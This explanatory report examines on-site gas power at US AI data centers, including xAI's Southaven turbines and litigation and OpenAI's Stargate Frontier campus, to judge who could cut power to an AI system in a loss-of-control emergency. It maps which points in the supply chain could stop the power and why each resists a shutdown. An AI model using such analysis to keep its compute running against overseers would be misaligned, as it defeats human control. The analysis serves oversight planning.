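# On-site power generation at AI data centers and what it means for cutting their power

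## How on-site power works and where the supply can stop

An AI data center is a building, or a campus of buildings, full of specialized processors that train AI models and run them for users. The largest campuses need at least 1,000 megawatts (MW), or one gigawatt (GW), which is roughly the output of a nuclear power plant. Until recently, nearly all of that electricity came over the public grid, and any generators on the site were backup power for when the main supply failed. Since 2024, developers in the United States have been putting power plants beside their data centers as the main supply. Most of these plants burn natural gas, and some of the campuses have no working connection to the grid.

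This change matters for AI safety because cutting the electricity to an AI system's machines is among the last resorts researchers discuss for "loss of control," a situation in which people can no longer adequately constrain the system. At an ordinary data center, the utility can cut the power by opening a switch on its own side of the fence. This would be an external shutdown, meaning one carried out by someone outside the site and its operating company. At a site that makes its own power, a grid operator, a gas supplier, a regulator or court, or a technician in a distant control room might be able to stop the supply, or only the people on site might. Who can do it depends on the wiring, on who runs each piece of equipment, and on how much energy the site has stored.

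### The meter and the four arrangements

A meter counts electricity at the point where a site's wires meet the grid's wires. The substations, transmission lines and power stations on the public side stand in front of the meter. The customer's switches, batteries and generators stand behind it. Beyond that the vocabulary is loose. Holbrook, Boswall and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026), in *What is So Hard About Behind-The-Meter Power For Datacenters?*, complain that people in the industry use "behind-the-meter", "off-grid", "islanded" and "co-located" as if they meant the same thing. The three are analysts at the research firm SemiAnalysis, and they sort sites by connection instead:

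- Grid-supplied: the public grid feeds the data center, and on-site generators are only backup.
- Grid-parallel: the grid and local generators can both feed the data center.
- Export-only: local generators feed the data center, and the grid connection carries surplus power out but may not bring power in for the data center.
- Off-grid: local generators feed the data center, and there is no operating grid connection.

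Grid-parallel sites vary in how much they depend on the grid and on their own plants. Holbrook and colleagues compare three configurations of a 1,000 MW data center. With 250 MW of local generation and the right to import 1,000 MW, the site draws 750 MW from the grid at full load. With 1,200 MW of local generation and the same import limit, the plant covers normal demand, and the grid could cover all of it if the plant failed. With 1,200 MW of local generation and an import limit of 250 MW, the plant has to supply at least 750 MW at full load. If it fails then, the operators must find 750 MW elsewhere or shut down that much computing.

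If the utility opens its switch, the site with 250 MW of its own generation loses three quarters of its supply. The sites with 1,200 MW can keep running at full load if their equipment can run islanded, meaning on the site's own generation while disconnected from the grid. The effect of cutting the grid connection therefore depends on whether the local plant is big enough for the load and can run alone.

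An export-only site is electrically part of the grid, even though it buys no electricity for its computers. The data center draws power from the alternating-current system of a co-located plant, meaning one beside it, and that system connects directly to the public grid. Generators on a shared alternating-current network turn in step, so when a large power station fails a hundred miles away, the frequency drops at the data center too, and the spinning mass of all the other machines slows the drop. Holbrook and colleagues think this connection can give a site better power where the grid is well run. But it gives the grid operator limited leverage, because the site takes no electricity from the grid that the operator could withhold. The operator can order the plant off the network, but a plant that can island will keep powering the data center.

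Many sites also move from one arrangement to another. Developers often use on-site generation as bridge power until a grid connection arrives, then keep the generators as backup. *A Phased Development Framework Enabling Islanded Operation of Sustainable AI Data Centers* (Ghosh, Mohammed and Sadi, 2026) lays out a typical schedule. Within about 24 months, the developer has generators, batteries and switches running with no link to the grid. By about month 36, the large transformer and high-voltage switch needed for that link are in place, but the site still has no grid power. The utility's supply arrives after 48 to 60 months, and a smaller set of generators stays on so that the site can run disconnected from the grid during disturbances. On that schedule, the data center computes for two or three years before the utility has any supply to cut off, and it can ride out a later cutoff using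 the remaining generators.

### Why developers build their own plants

Data centers generate power on site mainly because it is faster than waiting for a grid connection. They wait an average of four years for grid power, according to a Wood Mackenzie analyst cited in *Data Centers Are Finding a Surprising Way to Deploy Batteries*, a Bloomberg story published by Energy Connects in April 2026. The wait can reach seven years in Virginia's densest data center district, according to Thomas's *Bypassing the Grid*, a survey of on-site plants by his tracking firm, Cleanview. Some utilities temporarily stopped taking new data center customers. AEP Ohio signed no new data center agreements between March 2023 and July 2025 while it studied how 30,000 MW of extra demand would affect its network.

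Waiting is expensive because AI data centers bring in so much revenue. Thomas puts it at $10 billion to $12 billion per gigawatt per year. His example is a contract under which Microsoft pays Nebius, a company that rents out AI computing, $17.4 billion over five years for 300 MW, or $11.6 million per megawatt per year. Holbrook and colleagues give a much higher figure, up to $100 billion per gigawatt per year, from SemiAnalysis's own market model. The estimates differ mostly because Thomas counts rent for the machines, while SemiAnalysis counts what a company like Anthropic could earn by selling the output of its models.

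The power plant looks cheap compared with the site's revenue on either estimate. Holbrook and colleagues put its cost at about $5 billion for an islanded gigawatt of computing, which equals five or six months of revenue at Thomas's rate and less than three weeks at theirs. Even at $10 billion a year, a one-gigawatt site loses more than $1 million in revenue for every hour it is switched off, so the people best placed to cut the power have a strong reason to ask for good evidence first.

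### How far it has gone

Developers have announced far more on-site generation than they have built. By October 2026 they had announced more than 100 on-site gas plants at US data centers, totaling over 115 GW of planned capacity, according to Newsroom America's *Data center developers plan more than 100 off-grid gas plants* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review. Cleanview's figures in that story were 4.9 GW operating and 15.8 GW under construction. Earlier, in mid-2026, Thomas counted about 2 GW operating at four sites, out of roughly 90 GW announced.

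Some of that jump may come from a change in method. In *Data Center Developers Have Announced More Than 100 GW of Their Own Power Plants*, Thomas (2026) wrote on October 21 that operating capacity had "nearly doubled" since the earlier report, which would put it just under 4 GW. By then Cleanview had replaced its periodic reports with a tracker that follows each generating unit and changes daily. Capacity grew on either figure, but the exact multiple is uncertain.

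Estimates of the pipeline vary even more. *A stunning U.S. gas build-out is coming — maybe* (Axios, 2026) reports that the nonprofit Global Energy Monitor found 189 GW of gas capacity planned for on-site data center use by the middle of 2026. Jenny Martos, who wrote the analysis, said it was nearly impossible to tell the fanciful proposals from the serious ones. Permits are a somewhat firmer sign of what will be built. *Texas Clears the Way for OpenAI's 2.6 GW On-Site Gas Power Plant* (Thomas, 2026) reports that Texas data centers held permits for about 26 GW of on-site gas by November 20.

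Fewer sites depend mainly on their own plants. Axios' *Cracks appear in the vision of off-grid AI data centers* (2026) reports that the risk analysis firm Occam Edge tracks 12 projects in which on-site power is the primary supply, with a total announced capacity of 10.6 GW. The energy investor Jigar Shah told Axios that he expects much of the forecast off-grid capacity never to be built. Holbrook and colleagues are more optimistic, counting 75 GW of binding equipment orders, rather than announcements, for behind-the-meter AI computing. The sites that matter most today for who can cut the power are therefore few, but many more may follow within two or three years.

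### The fuel line

At a gas-powered site, a fuel line feeds generators, which send electricity through switchgear, with batteries alongside, to the server racks. An interruption at any point stops the racks once the energy stored downstream runs out.

A pipeline company usually controls the first stage. Its contract with the plant may be firm or interruptible. Under an interruptible contract, it can impose curtailment, a reduction in the gas a customer may take, when the line runs short. The company that runs the plant may not own the pipeline that supplies it. S&P Global reported that Williams, itself a pipeline company, planned a branch line of about 20 miles to connect its Socrates plants in Ohio to two interstate pipelines owned by other companies. An order to stop the gas would therefore go to a different company than an order to stop the generators.

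If the gas stops, the generators can run only on fuel the site has stored or can truck in. Holbrook and colleagues list tanks of liquefied natural gas and generators that can burn a second fuel among the protections a site may need. They also describe suppliers that truck in compressed gas while a permanent pipeline is being built. Stored fuel can keep the generators running for hours or days, depending on the size of the tanks. A site without it switches to its batteries almost at once.

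A few sites have no fuel supply that an outside company could cut off. Since June 2025, the developer Crusoe and the battery company Redwood Materials have run a small data center in Sparks, Nevada, on 12 MW of solar panels and 63 megawatt-hours (MWh) of used car batteries, with the grid as backup. Scaling this design to a gigawatt would take a lot of land and storage, which is one reason gas dominates on-site generation.

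### The generators

Gas turbines burn fuel to spin a shaft. Data centers mostly use compact models of tens of megawatts, some adapted from jet engines, because buyers of the largest and most efficient turbines may wait until the early 2030s. Reciprocating engines use pistons, like a truck engine, and produce about 0.5 to 20 MW each, so a big campus needs dozens or hundreds of them. Fuel cells turn gas into electricity through a chemical reaction, without burning it. They emit little nitrogen oxide, which makes air permits easier to get. Bloom Energy has nearly all the fuel cell orders. Nuclear reactors use the heat of fission to make steam for a turbine. Some data center companies have contracts for power from existing reactors, but new reactors built for data centers are still years away. Fermi America, for example, has announced four for its Texas campus, but Thomas found that its first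 2 GW of generation would be entirely gas.

Who controls the generators depends on the business deal. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, built a power plant for its own use. Elsewhere the data center's developer runs the plant, or an energy company such as Williams or VoltaGrid sells electricity to the site under a long contract. Bloom does most of the work of operating and maintaining its fuel cells. The company running an AI model may therefore rent space from one firm, buy power from another, and have no authority over the generators. Holbrook and colleagues expect a permanent off-grid plant to need daily staffing, remote monitoring and people nearby who can respond. Remote monitoring does not always include remote control, so staff in a distant control room may be able to watch a turbine but not stop it.

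Designers also build in spare units so that the site keeps running when one fails. Losing one of twenty 20 MW machines removes a twentieth of the supply, whereas a site with a single 400 MW turbine has nothing to replace it when it trips. For the same reason, a shutdown order that applies to only one machine, or to only one of several plant operators on a campus, leaves most of the computers running.

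When every generator stops, the load passes to batteries and then to diesel backup if the site has it. Diesel can last much longer than batteries. Axios reported that in July 2026 a small off-grid data center in Virginia ran on diesel for the 24 hours its gas turbines were out.

### The switchgear

Switchgear connects the generators to the buildings through circuit breakers, which are large protective switches. In the design that Ghosh and colleagues describe, the breakers connect the generators, batteries and data center buildings to a common conductor, or bus, at 13,200 or 34,500 volts. Staff of the power plant or of the data center operate the breakers, depending on where the contract divides the plant from the data center.

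The number of breakers a site needs depends on the voltage, because the maximum power through a three-phase breaker is √3 × voltage × current. Ghosh and colleagues specify breakers of 2,000 to 3,000 amperes. At 13,200 volts, a 3,000-ampere breaker can carry about 69 MW, so a 1,000 MW data center would need at least fifteen to feed its buildings, plus any spares. A site that takes all its power from the grid receives it at a much higher voltage over a few lines, where the utility has its own switches. An off-grid campus with this layout has no such lines, so an orderly shutdown requires opening many breakers or stopping the plant itself.

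How long servers keep running after a breaker opens also depends on where the breaker is. If operators open the breaker to a building, they cut the building off from both the generators and the large batteries on the bus. Only equipment inside the building, or wired directly to it, can then carry the load.

### The batteries

Off-grid gas sites have batteries mainly because the power demand of AI computing fluctuates in ways that are hard for a turbine to handle. During training, thousands of processors calculate together, pause together to exchange results, and start again. Demand dips for a few milliseconds at each pause, and for up to several seconds when the network between the processors has a problem. When a long training job ends and no other is waiting, demand can drop sharply. Holbrook and colleagues report that the load at xAI's first Memphis data center fluctuated by 10 to 20 MW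 several times a second.

Gas turbines cannot change their output fast enough to follow the swings in the processors' power draw. Ghosh and colleagues give a ramp rate of 10 to 15% of load per minute. At the faster rate, ten 30 MW turbines together change their output by 45 MW in a minute, or less than 1 MW in a second. Reciprocating engines can ramp at more than 100% per minute, but that is still too slow for swings within a second. A site running without the public grid has only a handful of generators to absorb each sudden change in load, which a great many spinning machines would share on the grid. Repeated jolts can twist and wear out the generators' shafts. Batteries respond in about a tenth of a second, absorbing power when the processors pause and releasing it when they resume. Fuel cells get similar help from supercapacitors, which hold little energy but release it within milliseconds.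 Software can also reduce the problem by making the processors change their power draw more gradually.

The same batteries can power the site when generators fail. A battery's power rating, in megawatts, limits how much of the site it can run, and its storage capacity, in megawatt-hours, determines how long it can last at a given load. Williams is building a 350 MW gas plant next to Meta's planned data center near Bowling Green, Ohio. Cleanview's *Meta Bowling Green (Apollo)* lists 176 Tesla battery containers that together hold 678 MWh and deliver up to 339 MW, 11 MW less than the plant's capacity. They could run for two hours at full power or four hours at half power.

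The batteries would last at most two hours, because operators who use batteries for smoothing keep them partly charged to leave room for incoming energy. The design has also changed at least once. Ohio Power Siting Board's *OPSB authorizes construction of Wood County power plant* (2026), which announced the state's approval in February, listed only about 120 MW of batteries. The 678 MWh figure appears in an amended application that Williams filed in March, according to New Project Media's *Williams to apply for 500 MW gas, 260 MW BESS project*.

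Bowling Green also doesn't fit neatly into any of the four arrangements. The siting board said the gas plant will have no physical connection to the grid, but Cleanview found that the data center itself connects to the network of the utility FirstEnergy. Cutting the data center's power from outside could therefore require two companies to act, with FirstEnergy disconnecting it from the grid and another company shutting off the plant or its gas supply.

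Other sites have less battery power relative to their generating capacity. Knox Pages' *OPSB authorizes construction of Licking County power plant* (2026) reports that a 250 MW plant the Ohio board approved in June for another data center will have 116 MW of batteries to handle swings in demand and unplanned outages. Holbrook and colleagues report that battery capacity averages half of gas capacity across the data center customers of Liberty Energy, an on-site power supplier. If every generator at such a site stopped under full load, the batteries could not carry the whole load, and operators or automatic controls would have to cut some of the computing immediately.

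People disagree about how well these sites will withstand interruptions. A Williams executive told a power industry conference that batteries help its plants reach 99.999% reliability, which allows about five minutes of outage a year, Energy Connects reported. Holbrook and colleagues have seen projects plan for 99% or 99.9% while running without the grid, which allows roughly three and a half days or nine hours of outage a year, and improve on that only once they connect to it. Few large off-grid sites have run long enough to test either set of figures.

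### The server racks

The data center's operator and its tenants control the last stage. They can stop a program or shut down the servers without cutting the power supply. Many data centers also have an on-site emergency power-off control that immediately cuts electricity to a room or building.

A conventional data center has an uninterruptible power supply, with batteries that usually run the servers for some minutes while backup generators start. AI sites increasingly have less backup power. Microsoft says that its Fairwater site in Atlanta, which relies on a dependable grid supply, has neither on-site generation nor an uninterruptible supply for its AI processors. A break in the grid supply would therefore stop those processors almost immediately. Some racks contain small batteries or capacitors, but engineers add these to smooth quick bursts of power.

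Training tolerates such interruptions better than serving users does. Training programs save their progress at intervals, as Thomas points out, and can resume from the last save when power returns. A power cut leaves the model intact on the site's storage drives, and the power may not stay off for long. According to Ghosh and colleagues, a turbine starts in about ten minutes and a reciprocating engine in 30 seconds to five minutes. An off-grid plant may also be able to restart without outside electricity, which is called a "black start". The plan for Bowling Green includes two diesel generators of up to 1,000 kilowatts each for this purpose.

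## xAI in Memphis and Southaven: turbines, permits and the courts

A gas-fired plant needs an air permit, so a pollution regulator or a court can in principle stop a plant that no grid operator could cut off. Opponents of xAI's turbines have been trying to get regulators and courts to do this since 2024. xAI trains and runs its chatbot, Grok, at two data centers in Memphis, Tennessee, called Colossus 1 and Colossus 2. It started running gas turbines for both before it had air permits.

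### Colossus 1

The Memphis chamber of commerce announced Colossus 1 on June 5, 2024, and turbines began arriving soon afterward. These dates come from *Inside Memphis' fight against xAI*, a timeline by the Southern Environmental Law Center (SELC), whose lawyers represent the turbines' opponents. That August, SELC asked the Shelby County Health Department, the local air regulator, for the turbines' permits and learned there were none. xAI applied in January 2025 to run 15 turbines. In April, SELC photographed 35 turbines from the air. The mayor of Memphis said only 15 were running, but SELC's thermal images from later that month showed more than 30 running.

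On June 17, 2025, the Southern Environmental Law Center (SELC) notified xAI that the NAACP intended to sue. xAI then removed all the unpermitted turbines from the site, according to SELC. No regulator or court had ordered it to. By then, turbines had been at the site for about a year, and the health department approved the permit for 15 of them two weeks after the letter.

Along with the permit, the department adopted a policy allowing any company to run "temporary" turbines without one. SELC appealed both decisions. In December 2025 the local air pollution board dismissed the appeals as moot, meaning a ruling would no longer make a practical difference.

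### Across the state line

xAI put the power plant for Colossus 2 in a different state from the data center. In July 2025 its subsidiary MZX Tech bought the site of a former power station in Southaven, Mississippi, just over the border from the data center. Shelby County's regulators have no authority there, so xAI had to deal with the Mississippi Department of Environmental Quality.

The department answered xAI's request in four days. On July 29, Whitlock (2025), who heads the department's air division, told the company in *Determination on Portable Gas-Fired Combustion Turbines* that its turbines needed no permits if each was "mobile," meaning it stayed attached to a flatbed trailer, and "temporary," meaning it stayed for less than 12 months. Whitlock also urged xAI to keep the pollution down. The first three turbines arrived three days later.

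By the fall, xAI had 18 turbines in Southaven. Around the end of the year it had 27, which could deliver about 500 MW. The plant grew fastest the following spring. According to an inventory in the Mississippi Commission on Environmental Quality's *Agreed Order* (2026), xAI added 31 turbines between March 24 and May 9. That brought the plant to 58 turbines with a rated capacity of 1,461 MW, or 1,387 MW in local weather. By mid-July it had 69, rated at 1,776 MW.

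Mississippi had set no limit on how many temporary turbines a company could run. Mississippi Today's *State sets dates to retire temporary xAI turbines* (2026) reports that xAI added the turbines without telling the state beforehand. In May the department told the news outlet that xAI did not have to notify it. When asked how many turbines a company could run this way, the department said it was "evaluating the situation."

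### When a turbine needs a permit

The Clean Air Act leaves most permitting to the states. Each state writes a plan for meeting federal air standards, and once the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) approves the plan, federal courts can enforce it. In an area that meets the standards, a company must get a permit before it builds a "major" source of pollution, which generally means one that could emit at least 250 tons of a regulated pollutant a year. The permit requires the best available pollution controls, and the public can comment before the state grants it. The NAACP's *Complaint* (2026) puts the potential emissions of the first 27 Southaven turbines at about 1,700 tons of nitrogen oxides a year, nearly seven times the threshold.

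Mississippi's plan exempts "mobile sources," and Whitlock's letter relied on that exemption. The NAACP argues that the term covers cars, trains and other machines that pollute while they move. Federal emission rules treat a turbine as stationary if it does not propel itself while working, even if it sits on a vehicle. The NAACP adds that Mississippi's list of exemptions does not include temporary equipment, and that these turbines do not look temporary. They stand on concrete pads, and some have exhaust stacks about three stories high.

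The EPA seemed to settle the question on January 9, 2026. SELC reports that the agency, in revising its emission standards for new turbines, stated that even portable or temporary turbines need permits. Five days later, according to SELC, xAI applied for a permit to run 41 turbines at Southaven. Mississippi's permit board approved it in March, eight weeks after the application, although the state says the process took about seven months.

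The permit allowed xAI to build 41 permanent turbines, which the company says will form a 1.2 GW plant. It did not cover the temporary trailer-mounted turbines, which were supplying power until the permanent ones were ready. SELC appealed the permit in April, arguing that the state had relied on data that understated the pollution. Meanwhile, xAI continued to run the temporary turbines and add more of them.

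### The NAACP's lawsuit

The Clean Air Act lets private citizens sue a polluter when regulators do not. For most claims they must give 60 days' notice, which leaves time for the EPA or the state to act first. If either takes the polluter to court and pursues the case diligently, the citizens cannot sue on those claims. The NAACP gave notice on February 13, 2026, and neither agency sued. On April 14, the sixtieth day, the NAACP sued xAI and MZX Tech in the federal court for northern Mississippi.

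The NAACP wants the court to declare that xAI broke the law and to order the company to shut off its turbines "unless and until" it has the required permits. It also asks for better pollution controls and a civil penalty of up to $124,426 for each day of violation, which xAI would pay to the US Treasury.

A final judgment could take years, so on May 6 the NAACP asked for a preliminary injunction, a court order that would stop the turbines while the case continued. When it announced the request, the NAACP said the plant had 33 unpermitted turbines. The state's later inventory listed 54 turbines on site that day.

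xAI's main defense is that the turbines are mobile and therefore exempt, as Mississippi's regulator had agreed. It also argued that the NAACP had no right to sue on its members' behalf. Route Fifty's *Department of Justice sides with Elon Musk’s xAI in Southaven lawsuit* (2026) reports two broader arguments from the same motion: that states have the main responsibility for carrying out federal air standards, and that citizen suits are unconstitutional because only the executive branch can enforce federal law. If the court accepted the last argument, no private group could use the Act to stop any plant.

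### The government takes xAI's side

On June 15 the Department of Justice asked to join the lawsuit as a plaintiff and then dismiss it (*The United States’ Motion for Intervention and Dismissal*, 2026). Harvard EELP's *A Legal Challenge with Major Implications for Citizen Suits* describes this as the first time the federal government had joined a citizen suit against a private defendant to seek the suit's dismissal.

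The department relied on the Act, which gives the United States the right to join a citizen suit at any time. A plaintiff can usually drop a case before the defendant files an answer, and the department claimed the same right, whether or not the NAACP agreed. It argued that the Constitution lets the executive branch decide when to enforce federal law, so the judge could not examine the government's reasons for ending the case.

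Cameron Stanley, the Defense Department's chief AI officer, declared that keeping Grok available was "a matter of paramount national security." He said Grok is one of three advanced commercial models suitable for critical operations on the military's secret and top-secret networks, and that it had helped US forces strike 2,000 targets in 96 hours during Operation Epic Fury, the campaign against Iran. He warned that if limits on energy or spare computing prevented the military from deploying and upgrading Grok, they would impair many of its tools.

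Mississippi also opposed the lawsuit. The state told the court that shutting down the turbines would immediately and substantially disrupt its economy. Governor Tate Reeves cited about $20 billion of xAI investment in the state, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's xAI Gets Trump DOJ Backing*. In July, E&E News' *EPA joins DOJ’s legal defense of Musk’s xAI* reported that EPA Administrator Lee Zeldin also backed the motion to end the lawsuit over the missing permits. Six months earlier, the EPA had stated that such turbines need permits.

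### Mississippi's retirement schedule

On July 30 the state and MZX Tech signed the agreed order, which set a date for each of the 69 temporary turbines to stop. The first three were due to reach their 12-month limit two days later. Because supply problems had delayed the permanent plant, the state let 13 of the 14 turbines with the best pollution controls run past 12 months, until December 31, 2026. The order also barred xAI from bringing in more temporary turbines after July 15 and required a report every two weeks on which turbines had stopped.

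Eleven turbines, with a combined output of about 273 MW, had to stop running between August 18 and August 28. In October, xAI told an appeals court that it had already shut down and removed "nearly a dozen." The next deadlines are on December 17, and the last is July 14, 2027. If xAI has removed only the turbines that were due, 58 remain, more than twice as many as the NAACP originally sued over.

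xAI proposed the schedule itself, and the state agreed that running the turbines without permits had not broken its rules. If xAI misses a deadline, the turbine in question loses its "mobile" status and needs a permit like any other. The state would still have to take enforcement action to make the company turn it off. Memphis Flyer's *Environmental Groups Call Out SpacexAI and MDEQ Over Agreed Order* reports that environmental groups objected to the deal because it would allow another year of what they consider illegal pollution.

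### The rulings

Judge Debra Brown had planned to hear evidence on the injunction on August 24, but the dispute over the government's role was still unresolved in the fall. *Trump Admin Backs Musk in Data Center Fight against NAACP* (Moltzen, 2026) reports that in early September government lawyers asked Brown either to let the United States join the case or to pause it while they appealed. They later went to the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the region, arguing that Brown had in effect refused by not issuing a written decision.

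xAI supported the government's request for a pause in a brief on October 12. As Bot Mutiny's *xAI Tells Court Military Uses Grok for Targeting* (2026) reports, the company told the appeals court that with an injunction, "the Grok tool would effectively cease to function," and that it would lose billions of dollars. xAI had every reason to make the harm sound large, but the brief does suggest how much it depends on the turbines. It also said that the Southaven facilities support Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. If so, an order meant to stop one company's AI could interrupt those of two others.

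The Dispute Index's *DOJ's xAI dismissal power rejected in NAACP pollution suit* (2026) explains that on October 20 Brown let the United States join the case but ruled that it could not end the case on its own. Bot Mutiny's *U.S. Moves to Block NAACP Suit Over xAI Grok Turbines* (2026) reports that three days later the government filed its own claim, asking Brown to declare that the NAACP could not proceed over the government's objection.

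On October 30, Brown also rejected xAI's motion to dismiss. She held that the NAACP had the right to sue and that the turbines were not "mobile sources" under Mississippi's plan. Bot Mutiny's *xAI Loses Bid to Dismiss NAACP Turbine Lawsuit* (2026) quotes her answer to the constitutional argument: citizens who sue over harm to themselves "are not exercising the federal government's executive power."

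The ruling on mobile sources undercuts xAI's main defense and the state's reason for exempting the turbines. But Brown was deciding only whether the lawsuit could go ahead, not whether xAI had violated the Act. By early December, seven months after the NAACP asked for an injunction, no decision on it had been reported.

### The penalty against the revenue

The maximum penalty of $124,426 a day is small compared with what a data center of this size can earn. Thomas's estimate for Cleanview is $10 billion to $12 billion of revenue per gigawatt per year, or $27 million to $33 million per gigawatt per day. The 27 turbines in the original complaint could deliver at least 495 MW, enough to support $13.6 million to $16.3 million of revenue a day. The maximum penalty is less than 1% of that, or 11 to 13 minutes of revenue. For the plant as it stood in May 2026, it is about 0.3% of potential daily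 revenue.

This calculation assumes that all the turbines' output goes to computing around the clock, and that xAI earns as much from its processors as Thomas's example company does by renting them out. In practice, cooling uses some of the power, and some turbines are spares. But even if xAI earned half as much, the penalty for the original 27 turbines would be less than 2% of revenue.

It also assumes one violation a day. If the court counted each of the 27 turbines as a separate violation, the maximum penalty would rise to $3.4 million a day, or 21% to 25% of revenue. A company could still be better off paying the penalty and continuing to run. At one violation a day, the maximum from August 1, 2025, when the first turbines arrived, to December 5, 2026, is about $61 million, or roughly four days of revenue at the smaller plant. The injunction is therefore a much more serious threat to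 xAI than the penalties.

### Permits as a way to stop a running plant

xAI got permission to run its turbines much faster than anyone could get a decision on stopping them.

| Step | Time taken |
|---|---|
| Mississippi exempts the temporary turbines | 4 days |
| First turbines arrive after the exemption | 3 days |
| Mississippi permits 41 permanent turbines | 8 weeks by SELC's dates, about 7 months by the state's |
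| NAACP waits after giving notice of its lawsuit | 60 days |
| Judge rejects the government's bid to end the case | 18 weeks |
| Judge rules on xAI's motion to dismiss | About 4.5 months |
| NAACP's request to stop the turbines during the case | No reported decision after 7 months |

No regulator or court is known to have ordered xAI to shut off a turbine against its wishes. The company removed turbines from Colossus 1 under threat of a lawsuit, and from Southaven on a schedule it had proposed. Legal pressure may well have influenced both decisions, but xAI had time to arrange other power first. In an emergency, opponents of a shutdown could keep the machines running by delaying the order, even if they eventually lost in court. A bitcoin mine with its own gas plant can likewise keep running while it fights over a permit.

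A court can move faster than this, especially if the government asks for the shutdown. The EPA can order a company to comply with the Clean Air Act or sue it for an injunction, and Mississippi can enforce its own permit rules, but here both wanted the turbines to stay on. So a private organization had to bring the case, and a judge had to decide whether it could. Brown's rulings allowed the case to continue, but the government's intervention added months of argument before the court had decided whether any turbine should stop.

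The Defense Department's involvement makes the problem harder, because the more the military relies on an AI model, the more reason the government has to keep the data centers that run it powered. If officials later had evidence that the model was dangerous, the agency best placed to demand a shutdown might also be one of the model's most important users.

Opponents will also have less leverage once xAI finishes its permanent plant, because that plant has a permit. The case against the temporary turbines rests mostly on their lack of permits. Once the 41 permanent turbines are running, opponents would have to overturn the permit or show that xAI had broken its terms. Neither would stop the plant quickly, and neither concerns whether the AI is safe.

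Even if a court granted an injunction, it would have to rely on the plant's operators to shut down the turbines. MZX Tech owns the Southaven plant and runs it with xAI. A judge could punish them for refusing, but that would take more time, and the plant could keep running in the meantime.

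## Shackelford County, Texas: a campus that depends on a gas pipeline

A campus with no grid connection still needs fuel, which usually comes through another company's pipeline. Stargate Frontier, under construction in Shackelford County, Texas, will be one of the largest campuses to depend on gas in this way. It belongs to Stargate, the data center program of OpenAI, Oracle and the Japanese investor SoftBank, and is about 20 km from the program's first site in Abilene. Its ten buildings will hold 1,400 MW of computing. Cleanview's *Stargate Frontier* lists no public plan to connect them to the grid, so the Texas grid operator will have no line it can disconnect to cut their power.

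### Who owns and runs the campus

Vantage Data Centers develops and operates the buildings. Oracle owns the AI chips and OpenAI uses them, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Shackelford*. VoltaGrid builds and manages the power plant, according to ConstructionOwners' *Oracle and OpenAI to Power New Texas Data Center Off the Grid* (2025). VoltaGrid also holds the plant's air permit. Energy Transfer, a Dallas pipeline company, supplies the gas.

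It is less clear who owns the engines. Holbrook and colleagues report that VoltaGrid guarantees the capacity and reliability of the power it sells, which suggests that VoltaGrid owns them. Whoever owns the engines, OpenAI can stop its own programs and Oracle can shut down its servers, but neither company runs the power plant. An order to stop the engines would go to VoltaGrid, and an order to cut off the gas would go to Energy Transfer.

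The campus does not appear to be running yet. Epoch AI counted no computing power online in July 2026 and expected the first building to be fully operational in August 2027. It based that estimate on the February 2027 completion date in a state construction filing, plus six months for installing and testing equipment. Cleanview compared Frontier's progress with Abilene's and expected first power between late 2026 and the second quarter of 2027. Holbrook and colleagues wrote in September 2026 that operations would start "imminently," but on November 20 Thomas still described the campus as under construction.

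The day before, Texas had given VoltaGrid a permit for 620 gas engines with a total capacity of 2,582 MW. Thomas notes that VoltaGrid's earlier permit allowed only 210 engines with a combined 709 MW, too little to supply half the campus. Governor-elect Gina Hinojosa, who takes office on January 19, campaigned on pausing data center permits but has said she will have no power to stop data centers that already have permits.

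### Why no single engine matters

The permit allows up to 250 engines of 3.22 MW each and up to 370 of 4.80 MW, arranged in ten power blocks. Each of the larger engines supplies less than 0.2% of the plant's capacity. If cooling and other equipment raise the campus's demand from 1,400 to 1,800 MW, VoltaGrid could still meet it after losing about 160 of the larger engines, or after losing three whole blocks if the blocks are equal in size and can share the load.

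VoltaGrid may install fewer engines than the permit allows. Its order from the engine maker INNIO is for 92 groups of 25 MW each, or 2,300 MW, and Oracle said the deal would supply its data centers across Texas, not only Frontier. With fewer engines, the reserve would be smaller, but losing one engine would still make almost no difference.

The plant's staff will routinely stop engines. In calculating overhaul intervals, Holbrook and colleagues assume that such engines run 8,000 hours a year. An engine on that schedule is off about 9% of the time, so more than 50 of the 620 would be idle on an average day while the computers ran normally. Stopping the campus through its generators therefore means getting VoltaGrid to stop nearly all of them.

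VoltaGrid also says its system works with "zero reliance on battery storage," according to Power Magazine's *Oracle Taps VoltaGrid for 2.3-GW Modular Gas Fleet*. That is surprising, because Ghosh and colleagues found piston engines too slow to follow the fastest swings in AI computing. The campus will have 20 diesel engines for restarting the plant after a blackout. At about 1.5 MW each, together they could carry only 2% of the computing load, and the rest would need gas.

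### How much gas a gigawatt burns

Another Texas campus, Nexus Hubbard, gives a way to estimate the fuel. Energy Transfer contracted to deliver 150 million cubic feet of gas a day there, which Holbrook and colleagues say is enough to run about 750 MW of piston engines:

150 million cubic feet ÷ 750 MW = 0.2 million cubic feet per megawatt per day

One gigawatt therefore needs about 200 million cubic feet of gas a day. That rate implies that the engines turn roughly 40% of the gas's energy into electricity, which is normal for machines of this kind. At the same rate, Frontier's 1,400 MW of computing would take 280 million cubic feet a day, not counting cooling, and all 620 engines at full power would burn about 516 million.

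A gas contract also limits how much of a campus can run. The developers of Nexus Hubbard have applied for an air permit covering 5,230 MW of generation. A plant that size would need about seven times the gas they have contracted, so unless they contract for more, they won't have the fuel to run most of it.

### Who may stop the gas

Energy Transfer has the most direct control over the campus's gas supply, but its contract limits when it can cut that supply. A firm contract commits the supplier to deliver up to a set quantity of gas each day at a named point, sometimes at a minimum pressure. Power Magazine reports that Energy Transfer will supply Oracle's Texas plants with firm gas from its network of pipelines and storage, so Frontier should not lose its gas just because other customers want more.

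Even firm contracts usually let a supplier suspend deliveries if the customer does not pay or if an event beyond the supplier's control prevents them. Concern about what a customer's computers are doing is not a standard reason. If Energy Transfer stopped deliveries for that reason, it could owe heavy damages, and VoltaGrid could ask a court to order the gas back on. On an interstate pipeline, the company would also need approval from the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) to end a service permanently.

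Closing the valves takes little time. Pipeline companies operate many of them from control rooms, and federal safety rules require the operators of most new large transmission lines to close the valves around a rupture within 30 minutes of identifying it. The engines would then run on the gas left in the pipe, which might last an hour or two.

The Texas Railroad Commission, which regulates oil, gas and pipelines within the state, decides who loses gas first in a shortage. Under its curtailment rule, a pipeline company must cut interruptible customers before firm ones, unless the commission has approved a different plan for that company. Homes, hospitals and other "human needs" users have the highest priority among firm customers. Power plants come second, ahead of industrial users.

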